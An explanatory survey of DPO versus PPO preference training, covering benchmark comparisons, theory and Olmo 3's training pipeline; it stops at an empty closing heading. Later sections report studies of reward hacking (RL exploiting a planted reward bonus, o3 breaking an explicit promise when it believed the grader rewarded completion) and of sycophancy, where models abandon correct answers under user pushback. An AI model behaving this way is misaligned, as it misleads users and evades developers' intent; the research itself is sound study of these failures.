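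## DPO and PPO trained on the same preference data

Well-tuned variants of DPO mostly score about the same. Unlike all of them, PPO trains the model on answers it generates during training. In theory, PPO and DPO optimise the same KL-penalised objective, so a fair comparison uses the same starting model and the same preference data for both.

### Five datasets, one starting model

Ivison and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 with Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model built on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO. For PPO, they trained the reward model on the same dataset and took the prompts from it, so neither method had extra labels. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, while Chatbot Arena had only 20,465. The table gives DPO's score first and PPO's second. It shows three of the six benchmark categories, but the average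 covers all six, which contain 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 56.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange (votes on a question site) | 56.7 / 57.3 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (volunteers) | 54.7 / 55.9 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF (human raters) | 57.8 / 57.9 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 |
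| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 / 58.7 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 / 62.2 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset. Its mean lead was only 0.7 points, but statistically significant. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The reasoning gain may come from PPO models being far more likely to work through a problem step by step without being shown how. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety is due to Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other.

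The data mattered more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the spread was still almost five points without the two Chatbot Arena sets. DPO on UltraFeedback beat PPO on any of the other four datasets. Ratings of separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, also worked better than a single overall rating. With UltraFeedback, averaging the separate ratings gave 61.0, compared with 60.3 for the overall score.

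### What Chatbot Arena shows about refusals

The base version of Llama 2 scored 32.7 for safety, and SFT alone raised this to 91.8, which left little room for preference training to improve it. Training on the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes lowered the score to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO, and training on the 2024 votes lowered it to 58.1 with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who voted generally preferred more toxic answers. The score averages XSTest with ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, so the drop may reflect both fewer refusals and more toxic text.

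Tülu 2's caution therefore came from its SFT examples, and both algorithms reduced it when the preference data favoured less cautious answers. This is unsurprising, because someone who asks a chatbot a risky question out of curiosity has little reason to vote for a chatbot that declines to answer. Training on HH-RLHF, whose labellers considered harmlessness, slightly raised the score under both methods. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings could make a model lose refusals in the same way with either algorithm.

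PPO lost about half as many points as DPO on the 2023 votes. Its explicit KL penalty may have kept it closer to the cautious starting model, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### What a separate reward model adds

PPO can use a reward model larger than the policy. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, the average score rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. The larger reward model was much better at choosing the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Its choices averaged 61.1 on the tasks in that test, compared with 56.9 for the smaller model's. Most of this advantage did not carry over into PPO training.

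PPO can also learn from prompts that have no answers or labels. A PPO model trained with the large reward model on prompts from the training half of the mathematics benchmark reached 62% accuracy, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Using those prompts with DPO would first require generating and labeling pairs of answers.

The ranking was the same with Llama 3 8B. The SFT model averaged 61.3, DPO 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter one 65.8. One sentence in the paper says DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but PPO has the higher scores in the paper's results table.

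### A larger gap in safety training

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found much bigger differences. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 answer pairs labeled for which answer is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. They marked the more helpful answer as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Separate evaluation models scored the results, measuring helpfulness relative to the model released with SafeRLHF.

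| Training | Safe answers | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| More SFT on safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| More SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| ... and no pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| ... and no pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
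| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Xu and colleagues attributed DPO's poor first result to a mismatch between the starting model and the data. The Alpaca model had not learned to write answers like those in SafeRLHF, and more SFT on the dataset's safe answers reduced the mismatch.

The labelling rule explains the effects of filtering. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO still trains the model to prefer one of them, so dropping those pairs made the model safer. Helpfulness decides the label only when both answers are safe. Dropping those pairs left no labels based on helpfulness, and the helpfulness score fell by more than five points. Every remaining pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer. Razin and colleagues' experiments with refusals had also worked best when most pairs were of this kind.

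Iterated DPO replaces the fixed dataset with new answers from the current model. A learned reward model labels these answers, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The trained model then generates the answers for the next round and becomes the reference model. Safety passed 99% in the second round, but helpfulness stayed around −3. One filtered version of DPO was more helpful than PPO started from the Alpaca model (2.46 against 1.69), but a fifth of its answers were unsafe. No version of DPO matched PPO on both helpfulness and safety.

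The safety rate does not penalise over-refusal. A model that refuses too often would score high on safety and low on helpfulness, but these two scores alone are not enough to confirm that iterated DPO over-refused.

PPO's advantage over DPO was modest on ordinary dialogue. For models trained on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterated DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

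### Code, where tests supply the reward

Xu and colleagues also trained models to solve programming problems. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so PPO needed no preferences or reward model. The results are for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. On APPS, a problem counts as solved if one of five programs works. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had passed the public tests.

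| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not run | not run | 0.0% |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After one epoch of training on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContests, the DPO model generated many meaningless fragments. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem can be very similar, and training may lower the likelihood of both.

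The choice of algorithm only partly explains these results. On CodeContests, DPO's pairs contained programs written by other people, while PPO tested programs its own model wrote. But training on the model's own programs was not enough on APPS, where iterated DPO did so and still scored below SFT. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly fewer than SFT's 30.0%.

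### Can DPO favour an answer that is not in the data?

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model that fits the data perfectly also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached this way. They illustrate this with one prompt, three possible answers and a dataset containing a single comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
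|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let a and b be the probabilities that the trained model gives to y₁ and y₂. The DPO loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{a}{0.5}-\log\frac{b}{0.5}\Big]\Big) = \log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

When b is 0, the loss is 0 for any positive a. The probability of y₃ doesn't appear in the formula, so the remaining 0.9 can go to y₃ without raising the loss. PPO cannot do this, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model never writes.

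The example shows that the bad policy minimizes the loss, but not that training would reach it. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO update then raises the score of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. Training that starts at the reference model therefore keeps the probability of y₃ at zero and moves towards PPO's policy. If training stops early, y₂ keeps some of its probability.

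In a language model, though, answers share weights instead of having separate scores, so an update for one answer can make another more probable, as when training on "No" and "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". Xu and colleagues saw this effect in a small neural network with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer, which was missing from the data, from 11% to 23%, while PPO kept such answers improbable. That increase is much smaller than the jump from 0 to 0.9 in the three-answer example.

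The example also assumes that the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's implicit reward is undefined in that case, and a language model normally gives every answer a nonzero probability. The KL penalty is then finite, which weakens PPO's protection. If the reference gives y₃ a probability of 0.1% and β is 0.1, a reward model that scores y₃ 0.84 points above y₁ is enough for the best policy to write y₃ about 90% of the time. So PPO can also favour an answer nobody compared if the reward model overrates it.

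### When the model cannot represent the best policy

DPO's derivation assumes that the model can take on any distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so raising one answer constrains what happens to others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show the consequences with three answers worth 2, 3 and 1 points of reward. Their model has a single weight θ and gives the answers probabilities in the ratio

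$$e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$$

At θ = 0, the three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People usually prefer the first, so DPO increases θ to match their preferences. But a higher θ also makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely. At θ = 0.5, its probability has fallen from 33% to 19%, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88. PPO with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead, because it measures how the reward changes across all the answers the model writes.

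Likelihood displacement depends on how training proceeds, but this failure occurs even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, provided β is large enough to keep the model near its starting point. It depends on which answers people compared. If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction.

A one-weight model is an extreme case, so the effect on a real model has to be measured. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term for every answer so the weights don't have to account for every preference. Before training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. After training, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The change to the loss helped, but the comparison did not include PPO.

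Reward models have limits too. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method wins, assuming unlimited data, depending on what each model can represent:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either may win |

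If the policy is the weak part, even DPO on fresh answers may not close the gap. If both are weak in the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally, and DPO on fresh answers can beat both. The table helps explain why experiments disagree. Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's lead in the studies by Ivison's and Xu's teams to good rewards. They attribute DPO's early win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' paper to a weak reward model.

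They also argue that DPO needs more data, because its policy has to give each token a probability that reflects the rewards of all the ways the answer could continue. This is harder to learn than scoring finished answers, which is all a reward model has to do. In a simplified task where only k of d features affect the reward, the error of a reward model trained on n pairs with an ideal estimator shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constants.

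The experiments support the theory but are small. They used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. When data were scarce, learning a separate reward gave more accurate preferences than DPO. The weak policy was created by freezing half of the model's layers, so the result doesn't show whether a LoRA adapter would have the same effect.

A different objection, from *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that DPO's loss can be low while the model remains more likely to write the rejected answer. The loss depends only on how far training moves the log-probability gap between the two answers from its value in the reference model. Suppose the chosen answer's reward is one point higher than the rejected one's and β is 0.1. The best policy then moves the gap by 10 nats in favour of the chosen answer. If the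 reference model favoured the rejected answer by 15 nats, the best policy still favours it by 5. Gaps this large arise easily with long answers, since a difference of 0.075 nats per token adds up to 15 over 200 tokens.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the two methods are no longer equivalent in such cases. This seems too strong, because under their own formula the best policy for RLHF also prefers the rejected answer. With a flexible enough model, DPO and RLHF still share the same optimum. The problem comes from combining a poor reference model with a penalty for moving away from it, and PPO does this too. In practice, this means checking what a DPO model writes rather than relying on a falling loss.

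### Why fresh answers help

Coverage describes how well the answers in a dataset represent those a model might write. Raheja and Pochhi summarise a theoretical result that offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every candidate policy, while online reinforcement learning only needs data that cover the best one. Offline methods have no evidence about answers missing from the data, whereas online methods generate their own answers during training, which can reveal that a promising answer is bad.

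This result relies on worst cases. Gopalan and colleagues note that the best-known counterexample shows that a bad policy fits the data, but not that DPO would produce it. In their own example, DPO fails even though coverage is perfect, since the starting model writes all three answers equally often. DPO can therefore fail despite good coverage if the model is too restricted.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why even plain DPO improves when the answers are on-policy. In each round, the current model writes pairs of answers, a judge labels them, and DPO updates the model. The first round moves the model somewhat closer to the best policy, so it writes more of the answers that policy would write, and the next batch of comparisons is more informative. The researchers call this the coverage improvement principle.

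In the worst case, an offline learner needs 100 times as many pairs to reduce the error tenfold. For on-policy DPO, the number of pairs grows only with the logarithm of the target accuracy, so going from an error of 0.1 to 0.01 about doubles it. The proof assumes that batches are big enough, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and that a simplified linear model can represent the best policy. Real judges have biases, and Kim and colleagues warn that training repeatedly on one AI judge's labels can cause overfitting. In their experiments with language models, on-policy DPO beat offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round, while some existing methods got worse with more rounds.

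On-policy DPO loses part of DPO's appeal because it needs a judge and has to generate answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a compromise: train an explicit preference model on the existing pairs, and train the language model on the preference model's graded probabilities instead of plain chosen and rejected labels.

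### A comparison on newer models

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are newer than Llama 2 but no longer current. All three methods used the same reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts. For DPO, the starting model generated eight answers to each prompt before training, and the reward model's scores determined the pairs. PPO also used eight answers per prompt, but the current model generated them during training. Both methods therefore used about 60,000 answers, and a major difference was which version of the model generated them. Learning rates and the number of passes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using answers from the current model.

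The paper mainly studies teaching models to reason before they answer, but the table shows the runs without such reasoning. The chat score runs from −100 to 100 and compares answers with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. IFEval again measures instruction following.

| Starting model, after SFT | Chat: SFT | Chat: DPO | Chat: PPO | IFEval: SFT | IFEval: DPO | IFEval: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
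| Llama 3.1 8B base | −63.3 | −51.8 | −51.8 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | −58.8 | −56.2 | −45.4 | 46.6 | 44.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −53.3 | −44.2 | −27.1 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | −56.2 | −53.3 | −42.7 | 61.6 | 62.1 | 63.8 |

PPO scored more than ten points higher than DPO on chat in three of the four cases and the same in the other. Across the main benchmarks, GRPO usually scored one to three points higher than PPO and about five points higher than DPO. Online methods have thus kept their lead on newer models with a strong reward model.

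On Llama, however, PPO lowered the IFEval score by more than eight points, while DPO did not lower it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model's trouble detecting whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas", so PPO improved the qualities the reward model could detect at the expense of following such instructions.

### How PPO goes wrong

Bhaskar and colleagues tested how quickly reinforcement learning exploits a faulty reward. They added half a standard deviation to the score of any answer containing the word "absolutely". Within 100 training steps, the share of answers with that word rose from 3% to 95%. A model that reasoned before answering reached 96% by step 70.

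The ordinary reward model's flaws were less obvious. After GRPO training without reasoning, answers were 166 words longer on average and had about seven more bullet points. The share that ended with bait for another question, such as an offer to explain more, rose by 18 percentage points, and the share that contained self-praise, such as "comprehensive" or "thorough", rose by 11 points. The team did not measure these habits in the DPO model, which was trained using the same reward model's scores and may well have picked up some of them.

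Longer training can hurt performance, as can a low KL penalty. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, continued PPO training kept raising AlpacaEval scores while scores on IFEval and school mathematics fell, so a developer who tracked only AlpacaEval would have trained for too long.

PPO is also easy to set up badly. With a batch size of 64, Xu and colleagues' basic version lowered Code Llama's success on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Rescaling alone beat iterated DPO's 34.2%, but PPO also needed the larger batches to beat SFT on these problems. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to their best Llama 3 run, the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's,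 and the reasoning score fell by 20 points even though those prompts should have helped it.

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even against its developer's wishes. Good behaviour in training cannot reveal this as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned copies on invented documents in which the two conflicted. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that values honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences.

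The copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences more, on average, on harmless coding style choices such as single or double quotes.

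This run trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training or preference-based RLHF, and the documents described a grader that checks code automatically. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be more aware of what earns reward in conversation than in code. The study tested neither DPO nor PPO with a preference-based reward model, so it does not show whether either would produce the same tendency.

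## DPO on answers written by existing models: Olmo 3

Developers can use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other, although the experiments so far compared them as alternatives. The Allen Institute for AI used both to train Olmo 3, which it described in December 2025. The process is unusually well documented because the institute published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage, so outsiders can measure what each stage changed. The institute also used a cheap form of DPO, in which the model being trained wrote none of the answers in the preference pairs.

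### The order of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main post-trained versions, each in 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the team prepared about 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 172,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

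The last stage uses a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. A program computes most of the rewards by comparing mathematical answers with a reference solution, running code against tests, and checking whether an answer obeys explicit constraints. For ordinary conversation, another language model, Qwen3-32B, grades the answers between 0 and 1.

### Learning from the gap between two answers

Olmo 3's DPO stage relies on delta learning, which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can improve by learning to prefer a mediocre answer to a worse one, even if it could already write a better answer than either, because the improvement depends on the difference in quality between the two (the delta).

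In their simplest experiment, they counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. DPO on the unequal pairs had taught the model to add headings, and it added far more than any example contained.

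The same thing happened with general quality. Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an earlier 8-billion-parameter model from the same institute, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They took chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as the model being trained, and rejected answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. Tülu 3's original pairs, which were built with much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, gave 63.0. Geng and colleagues needed no judge to build their pairs because they assumed that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4o judged it better in 80.5% of pairs.

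To explain why this works, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier in which each model is a direction in space, scored by the cosine of its angle to the ideal direction. Suppose the student scores 0.8, the chosen teacher 0.5 and the rejected teacher 0.3. Imitating the better teacher would lower the student's score towards 0.5. Preference training instead moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. This difference has a positive component in the ideal direction, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The teachers' errors also move the student in other directions, but in a space with many dimensions they are nearly unrelated to the student's own errors and seldom make them worse. If training goes on too long, though, the student starts to pick up the teachers' errors.

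A quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers does not always improve the student. In tests with 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse than before. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, an effect that Razin and colleagues described as likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect this does most harm when both answers are much better than the student's own, because the student then learns to avoid good behaviour.

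### The pairs behind Olmo 3

For Olmo 3's DPO pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after SFT. Training that model further with SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, while training it with DPO on the same answers, paired with Qwen3-0.6B's, raised it to 72.9.

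This result differs from those of Geng and colleagues because Qwen3-32B, which averages 83.2, is clearly better than the student. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that imitation failed because the model had already trained on better examples. With Zephyr, too, SFT on the chosen answers lowered the scores and DPO raised them.

The Instruct version added a second set of pairs, in which GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of models. The team's first attempt used a better judge and newer models than Olmo 2 had, but did no better than Olmo 2's old pairs. The likely reason is that nearly all the answers were good, which left little contrast. The team then made sure that weak models contributed answers to every prompt, and took the worst answer as the rejected one. These are averages over nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model:

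| Preference pairs | Average |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| GPT-judged, first attempt | 55.4 |
| GPT-judged, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| GPT-judged, with the worst answer also taken as rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-judged | 60.4 |

The two sets worked better together than separately, although about two thirds of the extra gain over delta learning came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard. The final dataset also has 10,000 multi-turn conversations, where the two answers differ only in the last turn.

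Both methods favoured long answers. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one, so DPO would have taught the model to write overly long answers. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the team therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered scores in mathematics, where longer answers help, but the team preferred the shorter answers when reading them. The 7-billion-parameter model with length control also scored better after reinforcement learning, possibly because concise answers made better use of that stage's 8,000-token limit.

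More pairs did not always help. Chat and logic scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 delta-learning pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still improving at that point. The team tuned the amount of data as a setting, like the learning rate.

### Scores after each stage

The table follows the Instruct models from stage to stage. The larger one is Olmo 3.1, a slightly later release.

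| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 18.0 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
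| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced all of the improvement in chat. It roughly doubled the smaller model's AlpacaEval score and added 27.5 points to the larger one's, but reinforcement learning then reversed some of that improvement. DPO also greatly improved reasoning before any program had checked an answer. It accounted for about half of the smaller model's total gain on AIME, but less than a third of the larger one's.

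The results were different on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. DPO left the score almost unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which directly rewards obeying such constraints, raised it. In the Think models, DPO even lowered the score by two to three points, and reinforcement learning then raised it well above its level before DPO.

Safety was already high after SFT, whose data included about 110,000 safety prompts. DPO, which used about 27,000, did not change the smaller model's safety score and lowered the larger model's by three points. As with Tülu 2, the models' safe behavior came mainly from the SFT examples.

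To test whether DPO was still worthwhile before reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO first. The SFT model averaged 70.1. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 71.9, DPO alone to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. After reinforcement learning, the model without DPO sometimes matched the one with DPO on tasks that reinforcement learning targeted directly, but it remained behind on others, such as chat.

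### A habit that no benchmark was looking for

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model stands by a correct answer when a user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that Olmo 3 became much worse at this during DPO. They use the term "sycophantic agreement" for when a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

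The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, that all 49 of its models answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model then had to answer again with a single letter. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. In a separate test, the user proposed a particular wrong answer.

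| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Gives way to a plain objection | Gives way when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| SFT, then DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% | 81.7% |
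| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% | 98.2% |

The rate more than doubled with DPO and stayed at about that level through reinforcement learning. The delta-learning pairs had the larger effect. (The paper's text gives 35% for them instead of 38.1%, which doesn't change the order.) The finding is limited because the SFT model already gave way almost every time the user suggested an answer, as the last column shows. DPO made the model give way more often to a bare objection, the only kind the SFT model had mostly resisted.

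### How neutral pairs can pass on a habit

The training pairs contain almost nothing that resembles this test. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, none of which shows a model abandoning a correct answer. A judge model found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the rejected one 89% of the time. A person reading the data would conclude that, if anything, it discourages sycophancy.

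Blank and colleagues trace the habit to the two models that wrote the answers. When one model C writes every chosen answer and another model R every rejected one, the labels only record who wrote what. Given two answers a and b, the probability that C wrote a and R wrote b is

$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

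where p_C and p_R are the probabilities the two models give to an answer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(p_C/p_R) as the reward. Putting that reward into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO therefore makes the student more like C wherever C differs from R, even if the difference is unrelated to quality. In the plain-objection test, Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. If the formula applied exactly to these questions, with β at 1, a student that starts at 12.5% would end up at about 79%. The student actually ended up at 38.1%, which is much lower but still nearly three times the rate of Qwen3-32B, the more sycophantic teacher. The model that learned to write 81 headings from examples with three headings had overshot in the same way.

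To test the explanation, the team trained students on 15 pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. In most of these pairs the better teacher was also the more sycophantic, so the effects of quality and sycophancy are hard to separate. Olmo 2 is an exception because its 32-billion-parameter version is less sycophantic than its 7-billion-parameter version. Training the student to prefer the larger model's answers left its sycophancy rate at 11.9%, while training it to prefer the smaller model's answers raised the rate to 17.9%, as the explanation predicts. But a student trained on answers from two small Llama models with nearly equal rates reached 21.9%, so the ratio does not fully explain the students' rates.

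The formula also describes only prompts like those in the training data, so it doesn't explain why a difference between two models' ordinary answers should affect how a student reacts to objections. Presumably, because the student uses the same weights for every prompt, training makes it more like one teacher and less like the other even in situations the data didn't cover.

Other preference methods had the same problem. KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two other variants all produced rates between 32% and 45%. SFT on the chosen answers had less than half of DPO's effect, since it does not train away from the model that wrote the rejected answers.

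### What this means for model-written data

Developers who train on other models' answers usually look for visible traces of those models. Ettinger and colleagues removed SFT examples that mentioned other developers, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Such filters cannot catch a habit that no single example shows. Blank and colleagues scored the pairs by how closely they matched the internal change in the sycophantic model and removed the 60,000 highest-scoring ones, but the rate did not fall. Training on random samples of the delta-learning pairs raised the rate gradually, from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 31.1% with 75,000.

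Developers have more control through their choice of teachers. Tülu 3 was trained on pairs of answers from a large pool of models, judged by GPT-4o, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues used the same prompts with answers from Olmo 3's two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend using teachers with similar sycophancy rates, or having a judge choose answers from a varied pool of models. Using only the judged pairs would have lowered Olmo 3's average benchmark score by about three points, however. A developer can also test both teachers for the habits that matter before generating any data.

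The formula is not specific to sycophancy. If the chosen model refuses more often or apologises at greater length than the rejected one, the student could inherit that too, much as it would from copied weights. The study tested only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual multiple-choice questions, and did not test refusals.

### DPO in open models since Olmo 3

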